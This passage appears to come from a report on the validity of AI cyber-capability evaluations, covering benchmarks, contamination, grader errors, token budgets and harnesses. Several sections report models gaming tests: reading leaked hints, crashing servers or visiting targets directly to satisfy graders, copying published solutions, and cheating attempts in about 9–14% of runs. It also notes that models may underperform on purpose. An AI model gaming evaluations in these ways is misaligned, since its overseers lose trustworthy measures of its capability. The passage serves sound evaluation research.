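Taking over The Last Ones is good evidence that a model can attack a small, badly defended network once someone has given it access. The range has no defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would trigger an alert. The designers also made sure that the range can be completed. The range is becoming too easy to show differences between the strongest models. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports that both Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol consistently took over the institute's simulated corporate network. The institute is building new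 ranges with active defenses.

### Open-weight models and months behind

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it or reliably keep safeguards on it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares such models with closed ones by release date, so it doesn't have to choose a cut-off. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the 70 tasks overall and in each of the four tiers. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months after Opus 4.5, matched it on the tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. In 2025, UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months.

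Defenders can easily use a lag measured in months, because it suggests how long they have before a capability is available without safeguards. But the lag doesn't describe the capability itself, and it can change because progress in closed models has sped up or slowed down. The July results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open-weight release later that month, also showed a lag. It was well behind the best US models but ahead of GLM-5.2, and it completed The Last Ones once.

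Price matters here because an attacker can make repeated attempts. One long run on the range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore try about 70 times with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help a lot, but only with attacks that V4-Pro sometimes completes.

### Time horizons

The four tiers are rather coarse. A time horizon replaces them with a continuous measure, the time a human expert would take to do the task. METR, which developed the method for software tasks, pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

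METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the probability that the model completes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. For example, take an invented model with a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1. It should succeed on 80% of 30-minute tasks and 10% of 18-hour tasks. So an evaluator who wanted 80% reliability and one who used Irregular's 10% cut-off would report figures for this model that differ by a factor of 36.

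A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and the model usually finishes much faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a professional does in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and its human testers start without the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs.

UK AISI applies the method to its narrow cyber tasks, usually at an 80% success threshold. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

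Several groups have estimated how fast these horizons grow. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an estimate from five cyber benchmarks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, conducted with ten security professionals. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updates the estimates for software tasks.

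| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models from 2019 to 2025 | Mostly software | 7 months |
| METR, models since 2023, old task suite | Mostly software | 165 days |
| METR, models since 2023, new task suite | Mostly software | 131 days |
| Peters, June 2025 | Cyber | About 5 months |
| UK AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months |
| UK AISI, February 2026, models since late 2024 | Cyber | 4.7 months |
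| Lyptus Research, models since 2019 | Cyber | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2024 | Cyber | 5.7 months |

The institute revised its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. The older figure implies that the horizon grows almost threefold in a year, and the newer one implies almost sixfold. Leaving out any single model moves the newer figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. In May 2026 the institute thought it was too early to say whether they had started a new trend.

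METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days largely because the test changed. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised others, which shifted the horizons of models that had already been released. Two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 rose by 55%. These shifts suggest that doubling times are rough estimates, though every one in the table is under a year.

The length of the horizons is less certain than their growth. Peters found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of June 2025, while UK AISI's figure for mid-2025 was over an hour. Peters gave each model one attempt per task and relied heavily on AI help to estimate how long the tasks take humans. The token budget also affects the measured horizon. If a capability level required a one-hour horizon, models from mid-2025 would have reached it in UK AISI's tests but not in Peters's.

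Human times for long tasks are particularly unreliable because METR has measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Errors in the times tend to make the fitted curve too flat, which lowers 80% horizons and can raise the best models' 50% horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

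### When a model solves the longest tasks

An evaluator needs tasks that a model often fails to find its time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% or 80%. If the model solves even the longest tasks, the results only set a lower limit on the horizon. Any long enough horizon fits the results about equally well, so the published number depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

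UK AISI has reached this point. Its longest narrow task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once the institute removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institute can still calculate time horizons only because it keeps that limit, so the horizons understate what the models can do. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

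*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* tests how well Astra reasons without writing out its steps. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the usual curve no longer fitted well. To get a rough estimate, the researchers added ten fake benchmarks with longer times. These let the curve fall, but the estimate then depends on made-up results.

Easy tests can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview looked similar at first because both scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks used to compare them. Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but this gap became visible in Epoch's combined cyber index only after harder benchmarks came out.

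### When "Hard" tasks aren't harder

Success curves and time horizons both assume that tasks harder for people are also harder for the model. Results from Irregular's FrontierCyber suite give reason to doubt this.

In FrontierCyber, a model gets a real phone, database or other system and a goal, such as reading a protected file. Nobody has planted a flaw, so nobody knows how hard the challenge is. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the company predicts difficulty from features such as the programming language, how closely others have already inspected the code, the strength of the defenses and the number of flaws an attacker would probably have to combine. It then groups the challenges into four bands. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

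| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved, out of 226 | 34 | 86 |

Sol's curve is nearly flat until it drops to zero. The small rise from Easy to Hard may be chance, but Sol should have done much better on Easy challenges if the predictions were right. Astra did best on Easy challenges, as predicted, but did better on Hard than on Medium.

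The level read from these curves depends on the cut-off and on how the evaluator treats a model that fails one band but passes a harder one, and both choices are arbitrary. With a 10% cut-off, both models are at Hard, although Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges. With a 50% cut-off, Astra is at Easy and Sol has no level. With a 35% cut-off, Astra passes Easy, fails Medium and passes Hard, so it is at Easy if the evaluator stops at the first failure and at Hard if the evaluator takes the highest band passed. With a 16% cut-off, Sol fails Easy and Medium but passes Hard.

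The predictions may be wrong for some systems. One overlooked flaw can make a well-defended program easy to break into. They may also be right for people but wrong for models, since a model can read through large amounts of tedious code that a person would give up on. Difficulty can also change quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a challenge in which Sol had to run code outside a restricted environment. Sol looked through the software's public history and found a fix made 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version didn't have the fix yet, so Sol was able to work out the flaw and exploit it, which would probably have been harder an hour earlier, before the fix was made.

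Irregular compares models only when they are tested on the same version of the suite and at the same time. Sol's score of 19 out of 197 challenges in an earlier evaluation therefore can't be compared with its later score of 34 out of 226.

The usual ordering, in which models solve easier tasks before harder ones, seems to hold better when the task designers know the solution. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* gives results for private tasks that its experts built and graded. Models improved steadily on the easy and medium tasks but scored near zero on the hard ones until mid-2025, then reached about 60% on those by late autumn. A level based on these results would have been meaningful, but attackers' real targets are more like the systems in FrontierCyber.

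Even on designed tasks, different measures of human difficulty can give conflicting results. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of UK AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, but failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks. Apparently, a task that takes a person all day can be easier for a model than one that requires ten years of experience.

### Grading tasks by who solves them

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates difficulty from results instead of predicting it. In its basic form, the probability that a model solves a task is

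p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

where a is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty. The analyst estimates both together, from a table of which models solved which tasks. If weak models often solve a supposedly hard task, its estimated difficulty goes down. METR's curve has much the same structure, except that METR fixes each task's difficulty in advance from the human time.

Applied to FrontierCyber, this method would move the Hard challenges that Sol solved down the scale, and a model's expected success rate would fall steadily with difficulty. Astra would get a higher ability estimate than Sol, as it clearly should. But the analyst would need results from many models on the same version of the suite, because two models aren't enough to separate the difficulties of 226 challenges. For the Elite challenges, the results show only that they were too hard for both models.

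After a run, Irregular checks its predictions against the solutions that models found and gives separate credit for partial progress. In one kind of phone challenge, for example, it installs an app with a unique name that the browser has no legitimate way to discover. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the goal. This makes the difficulty estimates more informative than they would be if they were based only on successes and failures.

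UK AISI and CAISI use a method inspired by item response theory to combine benchmark results into one score. Each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has an even chance on a task, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. The scale is useful for comparing models, but its scores don't correspond to levels of human skill, so someone still has to decide which score counts as "expert". Giving the same tasks to people with known experience would help, because it would place them on the same scale.

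Using a single score also assumes that one underlying ability explains most of the results. Kimi K3's results are hard to reconcile with that assumption. Its overall score came from one benchmark of 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It didn't turn any of them into an exploit that ran code of its choosing, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average. Yet Kimi K3 took over the whole network in The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. An analyst who had only its exploit results might reasonably have expected it to fail every time.

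## Whether the test measures the ability the label names

Evaluators can calculate a level correctly and still mislabel a model, because the tests may have measured something other than the ability the label names. Validity is the degree to which a test supports the conclusion drawn from its score. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) takes two ideas about validity from educational testing. Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. For example, a quiz on attack techniques might be good evidence that a model could tutor a junior analyst but poor evidence that it could break into a bank's network. Michael Kane described the reasoning from a test performance to a conclusion as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence.

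For a security label, that chain raises three questions. Does the test cover the ability? Some tests give credit for a proof of concept, an input that triggers a flaw. As Anthropic points out, this shows that the flaw is reachable, but not that an attacker could do any harm with it. Does the score come from the ability? A model that copies a flag from a published walkthrough gets the same mark as one that breaks in. And does the score predict success outside the test? A model that takes over an undefended practice network may set off an alarm within minutes on a real one. (The technical terms for coverage and prediction, as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains, are content validity and predictive validity.)

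### Coverage: Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon tested the cyber capabilities of its model Nova 2.0 Lite in three ways, and the results looked very different (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*).

The model scored above 85% on general knowledge tests of security concepts and terminology, about level with or slightly ahead of Amazon's earlier flagship models.

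Its practical results were much weaker. Amazon tested it on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and found a 7.5% improvement over the older Nova 1.0 Pro. If that means percentage points, the model solved three more challenges. Most of the gain came on challenges rated easy or very easy, and the model often needed step-by-step guidance. In one challenge, it found the flaw in a program and worked out which value in memory to change and what the new value should be, but it failed to write an exploit that made the change.

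Finally, expert testers tried the model on Hack The Box, a training platform with simulated company networks and private challenges whose solutions the model could not have seen. They let it work alone, gave it extra context where it failed, and then worked alongside it. They saw a marginal improvement in cloud security testing and concluded that the model was below Amazon's critical threshold.

Someone who saw only the knowledge scores could easily have mistaken Nova 2.0 Lite for a capable attacker. Knowledge tests are better for ruling out an ability than for confirming it, since a model that can't answer questions about how a flaw works is unlikely to exploit it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that question-and-answer tests alone may not reflect an attacker's higher-level skills.

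The expert testing matched Amazon's threshold most closely, but the threshold is about what a moderately skilled person could do with the model, and the testers were experts. Krishna and colleagues don't report how many testers or challenges there were. They also suggest that the model's weakness at exploitation fits a natural leaning toward education and defense. This confuses capability with willingness, since failing to write an exploit is no evidence of good intentions. Amazon's conclusion still seems right, because the practical tests and the expert testing agree.

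### A perfect score, partly from memory

Contamination occurs when a model has seen a test's answers, or something close to them, during training. It is hard to detect from a score alone, but OpenAI found a case in ExploitBench.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and the patch for each. The model gets five attempts per flaw. It earns partial credit for steps toward control of the program and full credit if any attempt runs arbitrary code. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%.

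OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains why the company distrusted this result. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw, CVE-2023-6702, and failed to build a working exploit from it. It then ran its code using a different flaw it remembered, CVE-2024-0517. The task was meant to show whether Astra could turn the flaw it was given into an exploit, so this did not count as success, although the skill would be useful against a target with out-of-date software. In another test, ExploitGym, an AI judge checks that the model used the intended flaw.

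OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, according to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Sol's score is too low because the test stopped after 300 turns. In a similar setup where it hit fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%.

Contamination probably doesn't account for the whole drop from 100% to 39%. The fresh test also required exploits to work in official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions. Comparing the two models is more informative. Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the old test and 3.4 times Sol's better score on the fresh one. The old test had made both models look more capable and closer in ability than they were.

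Astra also found two zero-days during the fresh test and used them in its exploits. Using flaws that weren't on the list was technically the same departure from the task as before, but Astra couldn't have remembered these flaws because nobody had published them.

Evaluators often use dates to control contamination. When Anthropic tested models on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, it counted only contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. This protection is temporary, because the next model may train on what people have since written about those flaws. Private tasks stay uncontaminated longer, but outsiders can't inspect them.

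### Grader errors and leaked hints

A grader can also be wrong about what a model did. SEC-bench Pro asks models to find 183 flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox and write inputs that trigger them. The public grader runs each input on patched and unpatched versions of the engine to decide whether the model triggered the intended flaw. OpenAI used this grader for Sol and later found that it couldn't reliably trace a failure to its cause, which limited the scores. For Astra, which scored 85.4%, OpenAI added a second AI agent that read the model's work and checked whether repairing the relevant code stopped the input from working. The public grader's fault probably made models look weaker, unlike the contamination in ExploitBench, which had made them look stronger.

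The third fault was in a biology test. Astra received five candidate proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but the instructions didn't reveal that. Some versions of the model saved during training worked it out because the name of a setting they could read contained the phrase "single_true". If credit required exactly the right selection, guessing among all possible selections would succeed about 3% of the time, while guessing a single protein would succeed 20% of the time. OpenAI had been using 30% as a sign that a model might be approaching its Critical level for biology, so the hint could have taken a model much of the way to that threshold without any knowledge of proteins.

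*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends checking separately whether a shortcut exists, whether the model uses it, and whether using it makes the score overstate the model's ability. In this case the shortcut existed and some versions of the model noticed it, but the released model scored 0%, so the shortcut can't have inflated its score. OpenAI retired the test anyway. It also retired a DNA design test that used other models' predictions as the correct answers, because a higher score might only mean that Astra had learned to copy those models' mistakes.

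### How large the errors are

Several groups have reviewed past test runs to count such problems. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman at CAISI searched old transcripts for cases where a model cheated by finding the solution somewhere or by satisfying the grader without doing the task. On Cybench, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded because the model had looked up an answer. On CAISI's internal CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known flaws, at least 4.8% succeeded because the model had crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw.

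Attempts to cheat are more common. UK AISI found them in every model it checked. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports attempts in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, with 475 runs per model. UK AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases.

A public test also called CVE-Bench has had similar trouble. Its designers became suspicious when an agent built on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept solving a complicated task. The agent was supposed to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server, but the grader checked only that the server had received a visit, so the agent visited it directly. In other tasks, agents had to attack a database with a time-delay command, but they could pass by putting the command where the database would never execute it. Zhu,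 Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that success rates fell by up to 10% after the first repair and by up to 32.5% after the second.

The most detailed audit is by Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* They ran six models on 240 capture-the-flag challenges from four public test sets and reconstructed how each model had obtained its flags. Of 1,056 flags, 72.9% followed an attack that the model had carried out. Human reviewers confirmed that the model had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning, without an observable attack. For the remaining 16.2%, they found neither an attack nor reasoning that supported the flag.

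Most of the unsupported flags, 151 of them, were exposed in the test environment, and only 17 came from memory or outside lookup. Developers who worry only about contamination could therefore miss the larger problem. Some tasks were also broken. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was meant to attack, but it called the challenge "well-known", produced the flag and was credited with a success. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target, read the organizers' published solution and was also credited with a success.

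When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for flags backed by an attack, every model's score fell by roughly 17 to 23 percentage points. This standard is strict because it also excludes flags that models legitimately reasoned out. Still, an error of this size could change a model's level. The hypothetical model in the previous section succeeded on 12% of expert tasks, just above the 10% cut-off. If a quarter of those successes were not backed by an attack, its score would drop to 9% and it would lose the expert label.

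The audit also changed the models' ranking. The correlation between their old and new ranks was 0.60, where 1 would mean no change. With only six models, a few swaps can change the correlation a lot, so the exact figure doesn't mean much.

Checking runs this way takes work because a person or an AI judge has to follow the whole run. Milner and colleagues tried a shortcut that classified each run by the command that first revealed the flag, but it barely distinguished real attacks from unsupported flags. Failed runs need the same attention, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits 150 of them to separate models' failures from grader errors and broken tasks. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, suggests that evaluators share transcripts or details of their review process. It also suggests releasing solutions only on request, because solutions posted openly can end up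 in the next model's training data.

### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. This can happen quickly. Irregular reports that the best score on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025.

OpenAI said it retired the two tests it had used to assess the High level, its internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, because they were saturated. For Astra it used four public tests (ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro and SRE-Bench) and two internal ones. These may soon be saturated too. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench and solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench within four attempts. In SRE-Bench, models must work out how a program functions without its source code. Its designers wrote the programs privately to prevent contamination, but an uncontaminated test can still be too easy.

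Retiring a test doesn't undermine a High label that a model already has. If the score was obtained legitimately, it still shows that the model can do those tasks. And if a later model is clearly stronger, OpenAI can reasonably call it High without repeating the old tests.

Weaker models are harder to place because the new tests may be too difficult to show whether a small, cheap model is High. On Sandbox Bench, one of the new internal tests, Sol broke into only one of 22 targets, even though OpenAI was already treating its models as High in cybersecurity when Sol came out. A small model that broke into none could be just below Sol or far below High. OpenAI would do well to keep the old tests for such cases.

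At the top of the scale, the label depends more on expert judgment. OpenAI placed Sol below Critical because the model couldn't carry out whole attacks on hardened targets by itself. For Astra, much of the evidence came from expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system, which match the definition more closely than another benchmark would.

### Success outside the test

Few studies have tested directly whether benchmark scores predict success on real systems. In December 2025, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* noted that nobody had comprehensively evaluated capable AI agents in live production environments.

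The results for Sol and Astra allow a rough comparison. FrontierCyber uses real products, so it is the closest of these tests to an attacker's work.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Find and trigger flaws in JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit older known flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | Work out how a program functions | 55.9% | 88.0% |
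| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws, with proof that the intended one was used | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| FrontierCyber | Attack current phones, databases and other products | 15% | 38% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 flaws | Exploit recent known flaws | 5.5% to 11.5% | 39.0% |

Astra beat Sol on every test, so any of them would have predicted which model did better on FrontierCyber. This is weak evidence for the tests, because the two models are far apart, and Milner and colleagues' results suggest that the order of closely matched models is much less stable. Most of the tests did not predict well how often a model would succeed. Sol, for example, scored 78.5% on ExploitBench but only 15% on current products. Scores on the fresh version of ExploitBench were much closer to both models' success rates, although with only two models that could be a coincidence.

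Another reason for the gap is that most benchmarks test one step of an attack at a time. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes that success on single steps doesn't reliably predict success on a whole attack. A model that completed each step 90% of the time would get through 32 steps in a row only about 3% of the time, if it had one try at each and the steps were independent. A model that notices its mistakes and tries again will do much better, but single-step tests barely measure that ability. Real attackers also have to find the vulnerable machines among many secure ones.

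An attack is even harder when opponents fight back. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) pitted teams of AI agents against each other in 20-minute matches, in which each side attacked the other's services while repairing its own. The attacks had very little success. But the matches were short and used 2025 models, and models have since improved at long tasks. By September 2026, Astra had solved nine of the ten long scenarios in another of Irregular's suites at least once.

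Benchmarks can also understate what models can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside testers using better supporting software have reportedly found cyber capabilities that developers had missed before release. Criminals were already using AI successfully when leading models scored around 50% or less on several benchmarks.

### Checking a published label

A reader can check most of these points from a system card or evaluation report:

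- Find out what earned credit. If the label is about carrying out attacks, at least some of the tests should require a complete attack, and correct answers or crashed programs aren't enough.
- Compare the age of the tasks with the model's knowledge cutoff. A high score on old public tasks needs support from newer or private ones.
- Look for a review of the transcripts, covering successes as well as failures, and for the number of results that it changed.
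- Be wary of scores near 0% or 100%, which reveal little about how two models compare.
- If the developer has retired the tests behind a level, find out how it would now recognize a model just below that level.
- Look for results on current, well-defended systems that nobody prepared for the test, and see how much help the model had.

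## What a model can do and what it shows under test

Even on a valid test, a model that fails might have succeeded with more time or better tools, so its score is a lower bound on its capability. But labeling a model as below a threshold sets an upper bound, because it means the model can't do what the threshold describes even when someone uses it well.

Developers often conclude that a model lacks a capability because it didn't show that capability under test. OpenAI calls its evaluations of Astra "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and warns that further training, longer runs or a different harness could bring out more. It also concludes that Astra isn't Critical in biology, because the model missed the threshold on all four relevant tests. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches none of the capability levels counts as an acceptable risk. *Beam Model Technical Report*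 (2026) describes a model's offensive ability as "competent but clearly bounded" based on 50 capture-the-flag challenges, run in a harness not tuned for cybersecurity. The results are good evidence that the model is competent, but much weaker evidence that its ability is clearly bounded.

### From "it failed" to "it cannot"

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, give a formal template for what they call a cyber inability argument, which a developer could use to show that a model's risk is acceptable. A simple version goes as follows. A model fails ten times to break into a patched server, and its developer concludes that it can't break into such servers. The conclusion depends on several premises:

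- The model was trying. In fact it may have refused, or done badly on purpose.
- It had enough tokens. It may have been making progress when it reached the limit.
- Ten attempts were enough. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time will still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.
- The harness was as good as an attacker's. An attacker may supply better tools and instructions, or train the model further.
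- The server was typical of the targets that the threshold is about. It may have been unusually secure.
- Attackers' methods won't improve while the label is in use. Someone may publish a better harness next month, and tokens may get cheaper.

If one of these premises is false, the model may still be incapable, but the ten failures are poor evidence of it.

Elicitation largely means ensuring that a model makes a full effort and has the tools it needs during a test. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as giving the model a command line, prompting it to break a task into parts, picking the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticize each other. According to the institute, research suggests that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Poor elicitation can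 therefore make a model look like one trained with a small fraction of its compute.

### Tokens and attempts

Evaluators limit how many tokens or steps a model may use, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025 these limits rarely mattered much, because models tended to get stuck before reaching them. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular and published in March 2026, found that newer models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. For about 8% of the institute's tasks, no model succeeded until the institute raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

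Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In the institute's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling, so the model would pass a 10% cut-off at around 4 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million would assign the model a lower level.

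Time horizons also depend heavily on the token budget, and UK AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task understates them. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since as of May the longest of these tasks took an expert 12 hours, but the increase is large even if the exact figure is wrong.

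A token limit reduces performance most on long tasks. The institute found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network, with a limit below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who set the limit at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that no model could take over the network. Newer models also gain more from a high limit than older ones do, so a fixed limit tends to understate the capability of the newest models most.

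Even 50 million tokens may be too few. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) analyzed ten models' results on 71 cyber tasks and found that all ten were still improving at that limit. A model counted as improving if its success rate was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. That is a low bar, so some of the models may have had little left to gain. On The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens, two of five models had leveled off, Mythos Preview near the top of the scale and Claude Sonnet 4.5 near the bottom. Sonnet's result is decent evidence of a limit on what the model can do, at least with that harness.

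Giving a model more tokens doesn't always improve its results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly ran out of tokens on Cybench but scored barely higher with a much larger budget. It seems to have been using its tokens unproductively. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that spending more raised success unevenly on Cybench and made no meaningful difference on a defensive test in which models investigated security records. On the defensive test, the extra money often paid for more searches after the model had already missed the key piece of evidence. UK AISI thinks compute helps most when a model can check its own work. That would give attackers an advantage over defenders, because an attacker can usually tell whether an exploit has worked.

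Irregular and the institute suggest using cost per success to choose a budget. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It starts high, falls as the budget becomes large enough for the task, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that won't succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical, but the model can do more with a larger one. If a $2 run succeeds 10% of the time and a $10 run 30% of the time, the shorter run costs $20 per success and the longer one $33. An attacker who wants a particular target that only longer runs can compromise will pay the extra.

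Evaluators can estimate the value of repeated attempts from runs they have already done. If a model succeeded in c of n runs, the probability that a random selection of k of those runs includes at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 3 successes in 12 runs, the figure for four attempts is about 75%. With no successes, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts, even if the model was merely unlucky. It has the same weakness as any other argument from failure.

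### What the harness contributes

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had models look for security flaws in a real program whose flaws were not yet public. Four of the models did this first with a minimal prompt, then with detailed instructions and a map of how the program's functions connect. The researchers scored the results by the number and severity of the flaws found.

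| Model | Change in score with the better prompt and map |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, a small open-weight model | +86% |
| GLM-5.1, a mid-tier open-weight model | +36% |
| Composer-2.5, a strong low-cost model | +20% |
| GPT-5.5 | +2% |

The change for GPT-5.5 is within the normal variation between runs. The model could apparently work out most of what the map supplied itself. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a basic harness understates the capability of weaker models most, whereas a tight token limit understates that of newer and stronger ones. On average, a single run found only 68% to 91% of the flaws that the same model found in two runs, depending on the model.

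The experiment tested one kind of help on one program, so it doesn't show that harnesses no longer matter for strong models. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) cites a comparison in which the same model scored from about 20% to 80% on 89 command-line tasks, depending on the harness.

Riegler and colleagues' own experiment used a model of only 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines. With an expert-built harness, the system found all nine. The harness searched the code for suspicious patterns, fed the program inputs that the researchers had designed to break it, and used a standard tool to detect memory errors. When the researchers removed the hand-made parts and left the model to work alone, it triggered none of the flaws. It identified the right line of code for two, and the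 type of flaw for only one of those.

This result came almost entirely from conventional tools, so it is weak evidence that the model had an ability that stayed hidden until someone built the right harness. Pattern searches and prepared inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and another part of the system also found the only flaw credited to the model. The researchers credit the result to the harness, which seems right. They had also tuned the harness on these same nine flaws through five versions, so they don't treat the perfect score as an estimate of how it would do on other software.

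A better harness can raise a score by bringing out the model's ability or by doing the work itself. Evaluators can tell which by replacing the model with a much weaker one, or removing it, and seeing how far the score falls. If it barely falls, the result is a poor reason to raise the model's capability level, although the whole system may still be dangerous.

Attackers can also improve a model without an expert's help. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested five ways to do this with an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen series. They gave the model more attempts and more steps per attempt, had it rewrite its own prompts and workflow, and trained it further on its own successful solutions. With 8 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, or the equivalent, an attacker could raise the model's score on a set of capture-the-flag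 tasks by more than 40% of its starting score. The tasks came from a competition for high school students and the final test had only 36 of them, so the size of the gain may not carry over to harder targets. But the gain took very little computing, and a developer that tests only the original version of an open-weight model would miss it.

A developer can check whether its in-house elicitation is good enough by inviting outsiders to do better. For *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) opened two capture-the-flag competitions to teams of AI agents and offered prizes. The AI teams reached the top 5% in a field of about 400 teams and the top 10% in a field of about 8,000. The prizes cost $7,500 in total, which is cheap for such a check.

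### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

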